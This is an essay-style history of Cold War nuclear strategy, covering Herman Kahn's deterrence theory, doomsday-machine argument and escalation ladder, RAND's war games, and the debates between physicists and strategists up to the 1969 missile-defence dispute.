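Kahn thought that people used the word "deterrence" for several different jobs. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, separated three:

- Type I deters a direct attack on the United States.
- Type II uses the threat of strategic attack to deter extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe.
- Type III deters smaller provocations, because the aggressor expects limited responses, military or not, that would make them unprofitable.

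A country may do well at one kind of deterrence and badly at another. Missiles in submarines can deter a direct attack on America without convincing anyone that a president would fire them to save Berlin.

Kahn worked through that case in a 1960 article for Air Force readers. He imagined a new Berlin crisis two or three years ahead, in which the United States had an excellent Type I deterrent but had neglected the other two. The Soviets gradually squeeze the city. American negotiators hint at violence but can't say what kind, because no specific threat would be believable. Moscow replies that it will kill any soldiers and burn any tanks that Washington sends, and that its rockets will deter anything larger. Washington then accepts a face-saving way of losing Berlin.

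Kahn then changed that last step. In the new version, Washington refuses to save face and makes the Soviets humiliate it in public. NATO would see that American protection was worthless unless something drastic happened, so American defence spending would roughly double, to about $100 billion a year, and the Europeans would rearm too. The Soviets would gain a city but, as after the Korean War, face a much stronger alliance. An American negotiator who understood this could use it as a threat, but not if he thought that doubling the budget meant bankruptcy.

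The method is to fix the forces on each side, let the players move in turn, and look for the point where a different choice leads to a different outcome. It works well for refuting claims that something cannot happen. For example, one believable alternative is enough to disprove the claim that the only choices over Berlin are war or surrender.

A scenario works badly as a forecast. Even if each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 33 per cent chance. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. Kahn based his claim that Congress would double the budget essentially on what had happened over Korea. Philip Green complained that Kahn gave readers no reason to think his scenarios likely, and that an assumption is only a personal opinion until someone gives a reason to believe it. Green's criticism is right about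 forecasts, but the Berlin scenario needed only to be possible to illustrate Kahn's point about bargaining.

### The table of postwar states

The most notorious page of *On Thermonuclear War* contains a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", which lists American death tolls and the time the economy would need to recover from each.

| Dead | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
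| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn asked whether the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead, and answered that across much of the range of possible wars, most would not. He was attacking the belief that every nuclear war would end in annihilation, so that no preparation could matter. The Hoover Institution sums up the lesson as "disasters come in very different sizes".

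Kahn's estimate that the United States would need ten years to recover from a war that killed 20 million people depends on assumptions about warning, fallout and economic growth. He divided the country into an "A country" of the biggest cities and a "B country" of small towns and farmland, and argued that the B country could survive without the A country and rebuild it in about ten years.

The amount of warning determines how many people are still in the cities when the bombs fall. Brodie counted 65 million people in 54 metropolitan areas. If the bombs destroy those areas and only 20 million people die, then 45 million, or about 70 per cent, must have left or reached adequate shelters. That takes hours at least, and probably a crisis slow enough for the government to order an evacuation. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had found that missiles would allow no time for that. Without evacuation or good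 shelters, the same attack could kill most of the 65 million, which would put the country between the rows for 40 and 80 million dead in Kahn's table.

Survivors in the countryside then have to live through the fallout. Its radiation fades by roughly a factor of ten for every sevenfold increase in time, so a dose rate of 1,000 units one hour after the explosion falls to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. People who stay under cover for two weeks avoid most of the radiation. Longer-lived substances such as strontium-90, which the body takes up like calcium and stores in bone, would still contaminate crops. Kahn proposed grading food by contamination. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction*, a 2011 blog post that strongly favours civil defence, reproduces the page where he proposed keeping the cleanest food for children and pregnant women. He suggested giving some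 of the worst to people over forty or fifty, most of whom would die of something else before they developed cancer. The plan is logical if people can measure, sort and transport the food and if they obey the rules.

The ten-year recovery also depends on how fast the economy grows. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years, which implies growth of about 7 per cent a year. Brodie's 54 areas held over 60 per cent of America's industrial capital. Replacing that in ten years would take growth of nearly 10 per cent a year, faster than the Soviet Union grew after a smaller loss. The Soviets also had no fallout to deal with, and they had trading partners and occupied countries that still had factories.

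Kahn listed the optimistic assumptions behind his recovery estimates. They included a favourable political environment, workers who kept their "bourgeois" virtues, and the hope that the factors the study neglected, such as fire damage, would not matter.

In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment returned to the problem in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which warned that an all-out attack would kill tens of millions of people immediately and that millions more, perhaps tens of millions, would probably die in the following months or years. The economy might also go into a downward spiral, because the surviving factories and farms would be much less useful without the transport, fuel and government that had connected them. The office could not calculate whether this would happen. It also had no good answer to whether people would use the best shelter available, on which Kahn's death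 tolls depended.

Kahn's general point survives this criticism, since a war that kills 10 million people is plainly different from one that kills 100 million. But the table doesn't show how far a shelter programme would move the country up it, which a planner has to know to judge whether the programme is worth its price. Kahn's figures are round numbers that double at almost every step, which suggests that he meant them as illustrations.

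### Shelters as a bargaining tool

Kahn had directed a study of these problems before writing the book. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) gave two reasons for protecting civilians. Shelters and recovery plans might allow the country to survive an attack and might also give the government more freedom of action in a crisis. The second reason connects shelters to Type II deterrence, because a president who can evacuate the cities and expects most Americans to live can more believably threaten to fight for Europe.

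The argument reached Congress in June 1959, when a subcommittee held five days of hearings on a hypothetical nuclear attack, at which Kahn testified. Lieutenant General James Gavin, a retired head of Army research, wrote that he considered the assumptions behind the attack scenario "entirely realistic", according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). The Federation of American Scientists reported that some witnesses thought an effective shelter system could greatly reduce casualties, and that the hearings had reopened the dispute about how shelters would affect strategy.

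A government that evacuates its cities before striking will lose fewer people to the enemy's reply, but a government taken by surprise has no time to evacuate. By Schelling's arithmetic, if evacuation cuts the losses from striking first from 90 to 40, against 100 from a surprise attack, the chance of enemy attack that would justify striking first falls from 90 per cent to 40. An enemy that sees the cities emptying knows this, so the more useful civil defence is for Type II threats, the more it may look like preparation for a first strike.

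Kahn knew the danger of looking "trigger-happy", but he still thought the United States needed a credible capacity to start, fight and finish a war. Refusing to have that capacity, he wrote, amounted to signing a non-aggression treaty with Moscow and guaranteeing it with nearly 200 million American hostages.

### The Doomsday Machine

Many people thought it safer to rely on the certainty of mutual destruction, and Kahn answered them by taking that idea to its limit. He wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, proof against accidents, and controllable. Then he imagined spending ten billion dollars on a device, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there.

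The Doomsday Machine solves the problem of credibility because it leaves the president no decision to make. An ordinary threat of total retaliation depends on a president who, as Kahn noted, might calm down and see that revenge could not undo the damage. The machine is also frightening and possibly quite cheap. By most of Kahn's tests it is better than any real weapon, but nobody can control it, and one malfunction would kill everybody.

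Kahn found that almost everyone rejected the machine, except for some scientists and engineers who thought only about making deterrence effective. He used that reaction to question policies that resembled the machine. He argued that if automatic destruction of the world is unacceptable because a mistake would be too terrible, then automatic retaliation that would kill several hundred million people also needs to be justified. In 1962 he asked whether it could be all right to risk half a billion or a billion people but not three billion.

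He also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would go off in response to lesser provocations that its owner had listed in advance. Even so large a threat would be of little help in smaller disputes, because the owner would have to define exactly which Soviet action in Berlin would set it off, and the Soviets could do anything just short of that.

The argument is good, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of Soviet intentions. But it doesn't show that Kahn's alternative was safe. A government could reject the machine and decide to keep a protected second-strike force, make few threats, and not try to win a nuclear war. Later readers often missed that Kahn was arguing against the machine, partly because Stanley Kubrick put a Doomsday Machine into his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose title character was partly based on Kahn.

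### "A moral tract on mass murder"

James Newman, a mathematician who had helped draft the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as counsel to a Senate committee, reviewed Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in *Scientific American* in March 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed or the book was a hoax. The magazine's editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined to print a reply and said he would rather think about how to prevent nuclear war.

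Kahn's manner did not help. He was a fat, cheerful man who talked so fast that he tripped over his sentences, and he joked about nuclear war. He told officers of the Strategic Air Command that they had no war plans, only "war-gasms". According to *rock to hide me* (2013), a post on a blog about nuclear history, the peace movement saw him as an American Eichmann. But people who met him often liked him, and he corresponded with pacifist groups.

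His reply became a book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (Kahn 1962). Its opening chapter, "In Defense of Thinking", compared his critics to Victorians who would not discuss forced prostitution and so made it easier for the trade to continue. He argued that refusing to think about nuclear war did nothing to prevent it and left a government less able to avoid the crises that might cause it. When critics complained of icy rationality, he was tempted to ask whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". He defended his tone by pointing out that nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's children during an operation.

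Some opponents said planning for irrational leaders was pointless. Kahn answered that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safe asylum without having the inmates design it.

These are strong answers to people who thought nobody should study the subject. Kahn even granted that some evils might shrink if people did not talk about them, but argued that nuclear war was not one of them. A critic could accept all of this and still doubt the estimate of ten years for recovery. Kahn said that his critics rarely attacked his methods and that he wished they would. But a reader who thinks the numbers are guesses may reasonably ask what they add to the debate besides a sense that such wars are manageable.

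Kahn thought the discussion had changed people's minds in a safer direction. He used to ask lecture audiences what the president should do if a Soviet bomb destroyed New York and nothing else happened. He recalled that around 1960 overwhelming majorities wanted some kind of large retaliation without contacting Moscow, but by 1965 most people said the president should get on the hot line. The evidence is Kahn's recollection of his own audiences, and the Cuban missile crisis had happened in between.

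### The ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn arranged the stages of a possible conflict between two nuclear powers as a ladder with 44 rungs. On rung 1, an "ostensible crisis", the two sides hint that a dispute could become serious, but neither believes it yet. On rung 21, an "exemplary" local nuclear war, one side uses a few nuclear weapons on the battlefield, mainly to show that it is willing to. On rung 44, "spasm or insensate war", both sides fire everything they can, with no plan for ending the fighting.

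Each side can usually win at the current rung by increasing its effort, as long as the other does not match it, so each is held back mostly by fear of the other's reaction. Suppose NATO is losing a conventional battle in Germany and fires two small nuclear weapons at Soviet troops. If escalation were automatic, the war would reach rung 44, the top of Kahn's ladder. But the ladder has more than twenty rungs in between where the war could stop, and the Soviets might also move back down. Kahn called the ladder a "methodological device" that lists options, and said that no path up it was inevitable.

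Kahn agreed with the firebreak theorists that the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest possible stopping place. Brodie wrote in the same year that battlefield nuclear weapons might well check a war. Kahn expected that the first use would probably make everyone extremely cautious, but that two or three uses would wear the barrier away, so the danger of uncontrolled escalation would be greater with the second, third or later use. He wrote that countries may not be able to restore a custom like nonuse once they have broken it.

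Both men were guessing, but a country could act on Kahn's guess and be wrong without disaster. It would have given up a useful threat by keeping the barrier, whereas a country that dropped the barrier could not restore it if Kahn was right.

The ladder's main weakness is that it ranks all conflicts on one scale and places both sides on that same scale. A Soviet general might not have regarded two weapons in Germany as a message. Kahn admitted that neither side's war planners necessarily understood any of this, and that a government might attack cities simply because it had not thought about what it was doing. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009), he said in the book's preface that he aimed to provide "propaedeutic and heuristic" methods, meaning aids to teaching and discovery.

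### RAND's two Cold War Games

A scenario contains only the moves its author thinks of. *Games Without Frontiers*, in the Harvard Political Review, quotes Schelling's remark that however rigorous people are, they cannot list the things that would never occur to them. A war game brings in opponents who may think of those things.

RAND's mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" in 1954. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, describes players who jointly managed nineteen countries with simple economies trading five commodities. They could form alliances, buy bases, sabotage each other and wage atomic war. The rules determined the results. Under one rule, a hydrogen bomb attack on a country that had not been hit the year before killed 30 per cent of its population, so a country of 160 million lost 48 million people. Olaf Helmer, the mathematician who had suggested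 bringing social scientists to RAND, wanted players to act like analogue computers that received information and produced decisions.

In one play, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied both. The final play covered about two years and ended in atomic war. The social scientists thought the game had no real politics. Helmer replied that he had not aimed for detailed realism. The designers concluded that they had learned something but had no definite results.

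Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two other social scientists then made a rival game with the same name. Teams of country specialists each played a government and did what they thought it would do, but the American team could try any strategy. Referees ruled out implausible moves and sometimes leaked secret ones. A group called "Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. The social scientists played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior diplomats joined the last game, in which thirteen participants worked almost full time for a month.

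In one episode the Soviet team modernised its forces but behaved peacefully, which caused more trouble than aggression would have. The European players stopped wanting to pay for defence and began to worry about how many Europeans an atomic war would kill. The team playing France changed its government and its promises so often that it exasperated the Americans. The allies' arguments also led to what the participants considered a useful analysis of how the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe.

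Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four plays. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled a "sense of crushing responsibility" and said that people who had called for bold policies in their publications became as cautious as the governments they had criticised. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference between the two games to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and moral judgment.

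That may be part of it, but the games differed in almost every other way. Mathematicians played one by moving pegs on a board, while diplomats and area specialists played the other. The social scientists also told most teams to predict what real governments would do, and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A player who followed that instruction would be cautious even without feeling anything.

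### Crisis games for officials

The social scientists' game spread to universities and government. According to Mises Wire, which is hostile to this kind of work, Schelling ran crisis games over two weekends during the 1961 Berlin crisis, with players including McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a consultant. Participants were struck by how difficult it was to get a fight started.

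Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, ran a long series of war games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Players rarely called the weapons immoral and instead talked about retaliation, whether using them would work, and what allies and the public would think. Of 77 participants who reported how involved they had felt, about 65 per cent chose "extreme" or "intense".

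Two out of 26 is about 8 per cent, but a real crisis would not necessarily have had an 8 per cent chance of going nuclear. Bloomfield's team chose the crises, the referees could calm them down or stir them up, and the players knew that they would go home afterwards. The players were not exhausted by two weeks of alerts, and no radar crew was sending them reports of incoming missiles that might be false. Changing the scenarios could have changed the rate as much as changing the players.

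The designers mostly claimed less than that. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) said that games could educate players, reveal problems for further research, and test a strategy before it was tried in real events. Their descriptions of the game support the first two claims best. Goldhamer had wanted slow play with long arguments about each move, and had said he was not trying to build a quick way of testing strategies. Four plays, each with different people and events, could not show that one policy worked better than another.

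In 1964 Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones argued about crisis games in a series of drafts that circulated inside RAND, with Schelling defending the games. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post, explains that Levine republished the arguments in 1991 because he thought they were still relevant. Shubik and Brewer (1971) had already reported two objections in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*: free-form games are unscientific because nobody can repeat them, and games with rigid rules cannot explore anything the rules leave out. RAND's two Cold War Games had each run into one of these problems.

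Repeating a game with different players helps a little. The Pentagon ran several on Vietnam in the 1960s. In the 1962 game, the team playing the communists said it had meant to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. The game's report warned that if American troops went in "they will be there for some time". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that later games, with other players and designs, reached much the same conclusion. The games were right, but an official reading the reports had no list of earlier games and their outcomes to show how much weight to give the reports.

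## How authority moved from physicists to strategists, and how far

In December 1956 Bernard Brodie had a talk ready for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, most of whose members were natural scientists. In *Scientific Progress and Political Science*, Brodie (1956) admitted that his own profession was coping badly with the atomic age. He wrote that hardly any American scholars worked on the border between military and political problems, and that even at RAND natural scientists far outnumbered social scientists.

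Less than six years later, in *Escape from Escalation* (1962), the British member of parliament Julian Critchley described a new breed of American civilians who worked on military problems. He named Kahn, Brodie, Morgenstern, Henry Kissinger and Paul Nitze, and said the group had great influence on American defence policy.

That same autumn Herman Wolk, a historian at SAC headquarters, warned against giving natural scientists too much weight in nuclear policy. He wrote in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) that events had pushed the scientist to "the center of the national and world stages". He discussed the physicists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Leo Szilard at length and mentioned nobody on Critchley's list. An observer in 1962 could still think of nuclear danger as the physicists' subject.

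### Who was read

The strategists' public rise began after Sputnik. Wohlstetter's essay on the balance of terror came out in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, and *Air Force Magazine* soon reprinted it. The magazine's editor, John Loosbrock, accepted only the part of the analysis that suited the Air Force. He agreed "wholeheartedly" with the essay's basic thesis, that the United States should count the weapons it would have left after an attack, but he rejected the argument for stronger conventional forces because, under existing budgets, the money would have to come from the bombers and missiles.

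In September 1960 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published the physicists' views since 1945, carried an article by the economist Thomas Schelling. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) examined how a nuclear war might start through accident, false alarm or malice, and discussed the novel *Red Alert*, which Kubrick later turned into *Dr. Strangelove*. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted this article too, so readers on both sides of the arms race debate learned about accidental war from the same RAND alumnus.

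Influence also ran from physicists to strategists. P.M.S. Blackett, the physicist who had corrected the depth charges, was one of the strategists' fiercest critics, but he sat on the first council of the Institute for Strategic Studies, which British writers on defence founded in London in 1958. Howard and Rhode, in *Obituary Blackett*, credit him with helping the institute through its early troubles and finding its offices.

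### Blackett's missing fact

The dispute over who was competent to discuss nuclear war began with a mistake by Blackett. In his 1956 book *Atomic Weapons and East-West Relations*, he decided it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility that the government was hiding an invention that made public judgment worthless. A few pages later he doubted a report, which was in fact true, that Americans had found a way to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. By 1958 this was widely known, and Wohlstetter wrote that it invalidated Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism.

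The formula that Wohlstetter and Hoffman used in 1954 gave a half-megaton warhead a little under an even chance of destroying an unprotected bomber. For a warhead of 20,000 tons, the size of the 1945 bombs, on the same missile, it gives a chance of only about 7 per cent. An attacker would need eight or nine of these missiles to match one with the larger warhead. Anyone who thought that only small warheads would fit could reasonably conclude that missiles were little threat to airfields.

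But warhead design is a physicist's subject, and Blackett was wrong about it because he lacked the secret data. RAND's analysts had the work of their colleague Bruno Augenstein, which showed that hydrogen bombs would fit on missiles and make up for the missiles' poor accuracy. The episode supports Wohlstetter's complaint, made by Oppenheimer five years earlier, that secrecy was an obstacle to sensible public debate. It doesn't show that physicists reason badly about strategy. People without clearances couldn't check RAND's facts, and they risked errors like Blackett's if they argued without them.

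### The argument over expertise

Blackett answered the strategists in the April 1961 issue of the magazine *Encounter*. *Trigger Fingers* (1961), in the London weekly *The Spectator*, welcomed his article as a demolition before April began. It also assured readers that the deterrents on both sides "really deter", the belief Wohlstetter had attacked.

Blackett's targets included game theory, whose influence he called almost wholly detrimental. He argued that investors and card players would have adopted it if it had any practical use, and that since they hadn't, it must be useless for the harder problems of war. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, thinks critics like Blackett were attacking a method the strategists hardly used. He quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who knew the group well and wrote in 1967 that most of them made no use of game theory and could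 not have explained it. A 1971 survey of 177 strategists outside government found only two mathematicians.

Blackett's other argument was much better. He accused the strategists of telling the West to prepare for whatever the Soviets could do, while expecting the Soviets to plan around what the West intended to do. If the United States built enough accurate missiles to destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground, and said it would never strike first, a Soviet planner following RAND's own rule would have to ignore the assurance and prepare for the attack those missiles made possible. Blackett called it absurd to suppose that Soviet planners would rely on the West's good opinion of itself. Green later cited the American decision to seek a clear first-strike capability as an example of short-run calculation that was irrational in the long run.

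The charge applies more to some strategists than to others. It applies to Kahn, who wanted the United States to have a credible capacity to start a war. It applies less to Schelling, who had worked out why each side's accurate weapons frighten the other, and to Wohlstetter, who listed fear of an American attack among the reasons Soviet leaders might strike.

Solly Zuckerman joined in the following January. He was an anatomist who had studied ape behaviour, advised British and American air commanders on bombing during the war, and become chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence. In *Judgment and control in modern warfare*, Zuckerman (1962) argued that operational research draws its strength from experience, and that less exact information leads to less exact conclusions, however sophisticated the mathematics. Blackett's group had records of many real attacks for its depth-charge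 study, whereas R-266 relied on an assumed number of Soviet bombs.

Wohlstetter replied with two essays, "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (1963) and "Strategy and the Natural Scientists" (1964). He mainly argued that scientists' laboratory work gives them no special authority on war and politics. He distrusted prophecy above all. In a 1963 passage reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he wrote that people should be extremely sceptical of sweeping predictions tied to demands for urgent and sweeping action, such as "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" and "Disarm or face world annihilation".

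Wohlstetter also cited Blackett's own record. In 1948 Blackett had written that a determined people would learn to stand atomic bombing, as the Germans had learned to stand ordinary bombing. By 1961 he thought the threat to Soviet cities was enough to keep the peace. Wohlstetter treated this as a swing from one extreme to the other, but the hydrogen bomb had been developed in between, and Brodie had changed his mind about several things for the same reason.

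The political scientist Avery Leiserson (1965), in *Scientists and the Policy Process*, thought that Wohlstetter's 1964 essay, with one by Brodie in the same volume, gave ample evidence of how fallible scientists' judgment was on policy questions. But Zuckerman (1964), reviewing the volume in *Scientists and Government*, called Wohlstetter's essay petulant and eloquent, and said that it gave no reason to think a scientist any worse at making policy than an economist or a student of politics. Brodie claimed scientific method for the strategists, but Zuckerman could not make out what the method was and suspected that it was remote from anything natural scientists did.

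Brodie had more or less conceded this eight years earlier. In his 1956 paper he wrote that the largest questions of national policy cannot be researched directly, so an expert has only his intuitions about them. Other people must accept or reject those intuitions based on their own intuitions about his ability, because he can offer no proof that would satisfy even himself. Brodie still thought a political scientist's intuitions about defence policy were likely to be better informed than a physicist's, because policy is part of what a political scientist studies, while a physicist who criticises it speaks only as a citizen.

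A reviewer of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* in The New York Review of Books took Zuckerman's doubt further. He thought the strategists had influenced defence thinking enormously, and in many ways for the better, but had "no political answers" and based many recommendations on slide-rule speculation. Each camp seems right about the limits of the other's expertise. Someone can know how a warhead works, or how many bombers would survive an attack, without knowing what Khrushchev wants. A government choosing between the two groups has more reason to trust whichever has done detailed work on the question at hand.

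Wohlstetter defended the bomber-base study in a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, after Zuckerman dismissed RAND's strategists as instant experts without influence. He described a team that included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer who had built overseas bases, two specialists in military costs and logistics, and a former combat bombardier. They worked for two years before presenting their results to the Air Force in a long series of briefings. He wrote that SAC adopted the main recommendation in a new emergency war plan in October 1953, and that the recommended system saved about nine billion dollars.

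Those dates put SAC's decision only months after the briefings began in the spring of 1953, which strengthens the case that RAND caused the change. But the study's main author gave those dates thirty-two years later. Zuckerman replied that in many years of work on British and NATO nuclear policy, he had never heard Wohlstetter's name from the people responsible for decisions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the government had classified the study Top Secret and barred foreigners from seeing it.

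### Into the Pentagon

In the spring of 1957 President Eisenhower's scientific advisers helped set up a panel to study fallout shelters. Its chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who also chaired RAND's board. The panel soon widened its subject to all of American defence and heard Wohlstetter's findings on SAC. Its report reached Eisenhower in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. It gave top priority to protecting the bombers and recommended about 44 billion dollars of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters. Eisenhower accepted little of this, but newspapers got hold of the main conclusions and the Democrats used them.

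The Gaither panel does not fit well with the idea that strategists pushed scientists aside. Scientists and engineers sponsored the panel, did much of its work, and took RAND's argument about vulnerability to the president. They included Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became President Kennedy's science adviser.

In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles. In a paper from about that time, partly reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter commented on Kennedy's national security speeches. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked more than thirty RAND colleagues for advice, including Charles Hitch, Alain Enthoven and William Kaufmann. Within two years, all three and Henry Rowen were working for Robert McNamara, the former president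 of the Ford Motor Company who had become Kennedy's defence secretary.

Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division, became the Pentagon's comptroller and reorganized its budget. Each service had been requesting money separately, so nobody had to compare an Air Force missile with a Navy submarine that could destroy the same city. Hitch grouped spending by purpose and projected it several years ahead. Officials could now compare weapons that served the same purpose and ask, as Brodie had about bombers and aircraft carriers in 1949, where another hundred million dollars would do the most good.

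Enthoven, an economist, ran the office that did these comparisons and became assistant secretary for systems analysis in 1965. He and his colleague Wayne Smith later published its best-known calculation, an estimate of what a given number of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
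| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Doubling the force from 400 to 800 delivered warheads raises deaths by nine percentage points and the destruction of industry by one, so the extra warheads add little damage. McNamara said that the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would deter an attack, and 400 delivered warheads were more than enough for that. The table gave him a strong argument against generals who wanted thousands more missiles. But it doesn't show how many deaths would deter a Soviet leader. An official who believed that deterrence required killing only 5 per cent of the population, or more than 50 per cent, could use the same table to argue for a very different force.

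*Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a history thesis on Kaufmann's career, follows him from Yale, where Brodie became his friend and mentor, through RAND to the Pentagon. Kaufmann had made his name in 1954 by attacking the Eisenhower government's policy of "massive retaliation", which threatened a nuclear reply to quite small aggressions. A threat is credible, he wrote, only if the enemy believes that the country can carry it out, that the damage would exceed whatever the enemy hoped to gain, and that the country would really do it. Massive retaliation failed this test because the United States had just fought in Korea for three years without using a nuclear weapon.

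Kaufmann worked for seven defence secretaries at the Pentagon and wrote many of their speeches and memoranda. According to Li, he never quite believed in the nuclear exchanges he helped to describe, and he wanted to spend the money on conventional forces.

In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, McNamara announced as official policy that in a nuclear war the United States would try to destroy the enemy's forces and spare its people, an idea the strategist Kaufmann had urged on him. Within a few years McNamara had stopped talking about it, partly because the Air Force was using it to ask for more missiles.

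In the 1985 exchange of letters, the journalist Thomas Powers wrote that the strategists had dominated the public debate and fooled themselves into thinking that they were running strategic policy as well. In his view, planning for an actual nuclear war stayed with the officers, and the strategists' real influence was on defence secretaries who desperately needed words to explain why it was safe to own weapons that were too dangerous to use. This fits Kaufmann very well, but it fits Hitch and Enthoven less well, because they helped decide how many missiles the country bought, and the officers had to plan with those.

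McNamara, at least, thought he had received more than words. In February 1965 he gave Wohlstetter the Defense Department's highest honour, which no one outside the department had received before.

### What the physicists kept

Economists mostly did not take the physicists' jobs. In 1958 the Pentagon created a powerful post to direct its research and engineering, and gave it to Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. When McNamara brought in Hitch as comptroller, he filled the research post with Harold Brown, another physicist who had run Livermore. Brown later became secretary of the Air Force and, in 1977, secretary of defence. The first RAND strategist to become defence secretary was James Schlesinger, an economist, in 1973.

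Natural scientists also gained a place in the White House. After Sputnik, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser and moved his scientific committee there. The post and the committee both outlasted his presidency, and the advisers under Kennedy and Johnson came from engineering and chemistry.

The two groups divided the work to some extent. York's and Brown's office assessed whether a weapon could be built and what it would do, while Hitch's and Enthoven's assessed how many to buy. The division broke down over questions that were both technical and political, the hardest of which was whether to stop testing nuclear weapons.

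In August 1960 Bethe argued in *The Atlantic* for a treaty to end nuclear tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, had shown that the Soviets might muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, so that existing instruments would miss it. Scientists on both sides accepted that this was possible. Bethe had met the Soviet negotiators at Geneva and believed they were sincere. Teller thought a treaty that nobody could police would make American security depend on Soviet honesty.

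Wolk used this dispute to show that physicists' advice often rests on political judgment. He was right, since Bethe and Teller agreed about the cavities but disagreed about the Soviets. The next year's events did not fully support either man. The Soviets broke the informal pause in testing in September 1961, but they announced it and tested in the open rather than cheating in the way Latter's theory made possible. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where instruments could detect them reliably, but not underground, so physics helped decide what the governments could agree on.

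The testing dispute also set physicists against each other, and a RAND man supplied the argument against a treaty, so the dispute is hard to describe as a contest between physicists and strategists.

### The missile-defence dispute

The two groups clashed in 1969. In March President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to protect America's Minuteman missile silos from a Soviet first strike. Much of the opposition came from natural scientists, including Bethe and Wiesner. They argued that an attacker could destroy the radars or overwhelm the interceptors, and that bombers and submarines would deter the Soviets even if many Minutemen were lost.

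Wohlstetter had left RAND by then and was a professor of political science at Chicago. According to Ulrich Menzel's *Wohlstetter, Albert*, he testified on the system before the Senate's Armed Services Committee. The sharpest clash was over how many Minutemen would survive without Safeguard if attacked by the Soviet missiles expected in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on weapons for the Pentagon, calculated that about a quarter would survive. Wohlstetter calculated about 5 per cent.

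A simplified example shows how two competent people could get such different answers. Suppose the Soviets aim two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying its silo, 250 silos survive. If each has a 78 per cent chance, only about 50 survive. By the formula used for the bomber shelters, the warheads need to be only about a third more accurate to produce the second result. In 1969 nobody in Washington knew how accurate Soviet missiles would be in 1975.

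That August, an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 tie. Wohlstetter then asked the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for the field Blackett had helped create, to examine how Safeguard's opponents had used their analyses. In September 1971 its committee reported that some of the opponents' calculations were misleading or mistaken, and it largely upheld Wohlstetter's criticisms of Rathjens.

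The panel of analysts thus sided with the strategist against the scientists on the arithmetic, but it did not say whether the country should build Safeguard. Critics inside and outside the society objected that it had ruled on the questions Wohlstetter raised and passed over most of the opponents' case, including the weakness of the radars. Even if only fifty Minutemen survived an attack, they could still strike fifty cities, and the submarines would be untouched. Wohlstetter's 1958 essay had left open how much retaliation was enough, and checking the calculations could not answer that question.

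Policy ended up closer to what the opponents of missile defence wanted. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two sites. The Americans finished one, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

By the time of the 1969 dispute, natural scientists had kept their positions and much of their influence, but they now argued in the strategists' terms. In 1945 Franck's committee had discussed an agreement between nations and the dispersal of cities. In 1969 a chemist opposing a weapon argued about the share of a retaliatory force that would survive a first strike, the measure Wohlstetter's group had used for bombers in 1954.

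### Whom the idea of stability served

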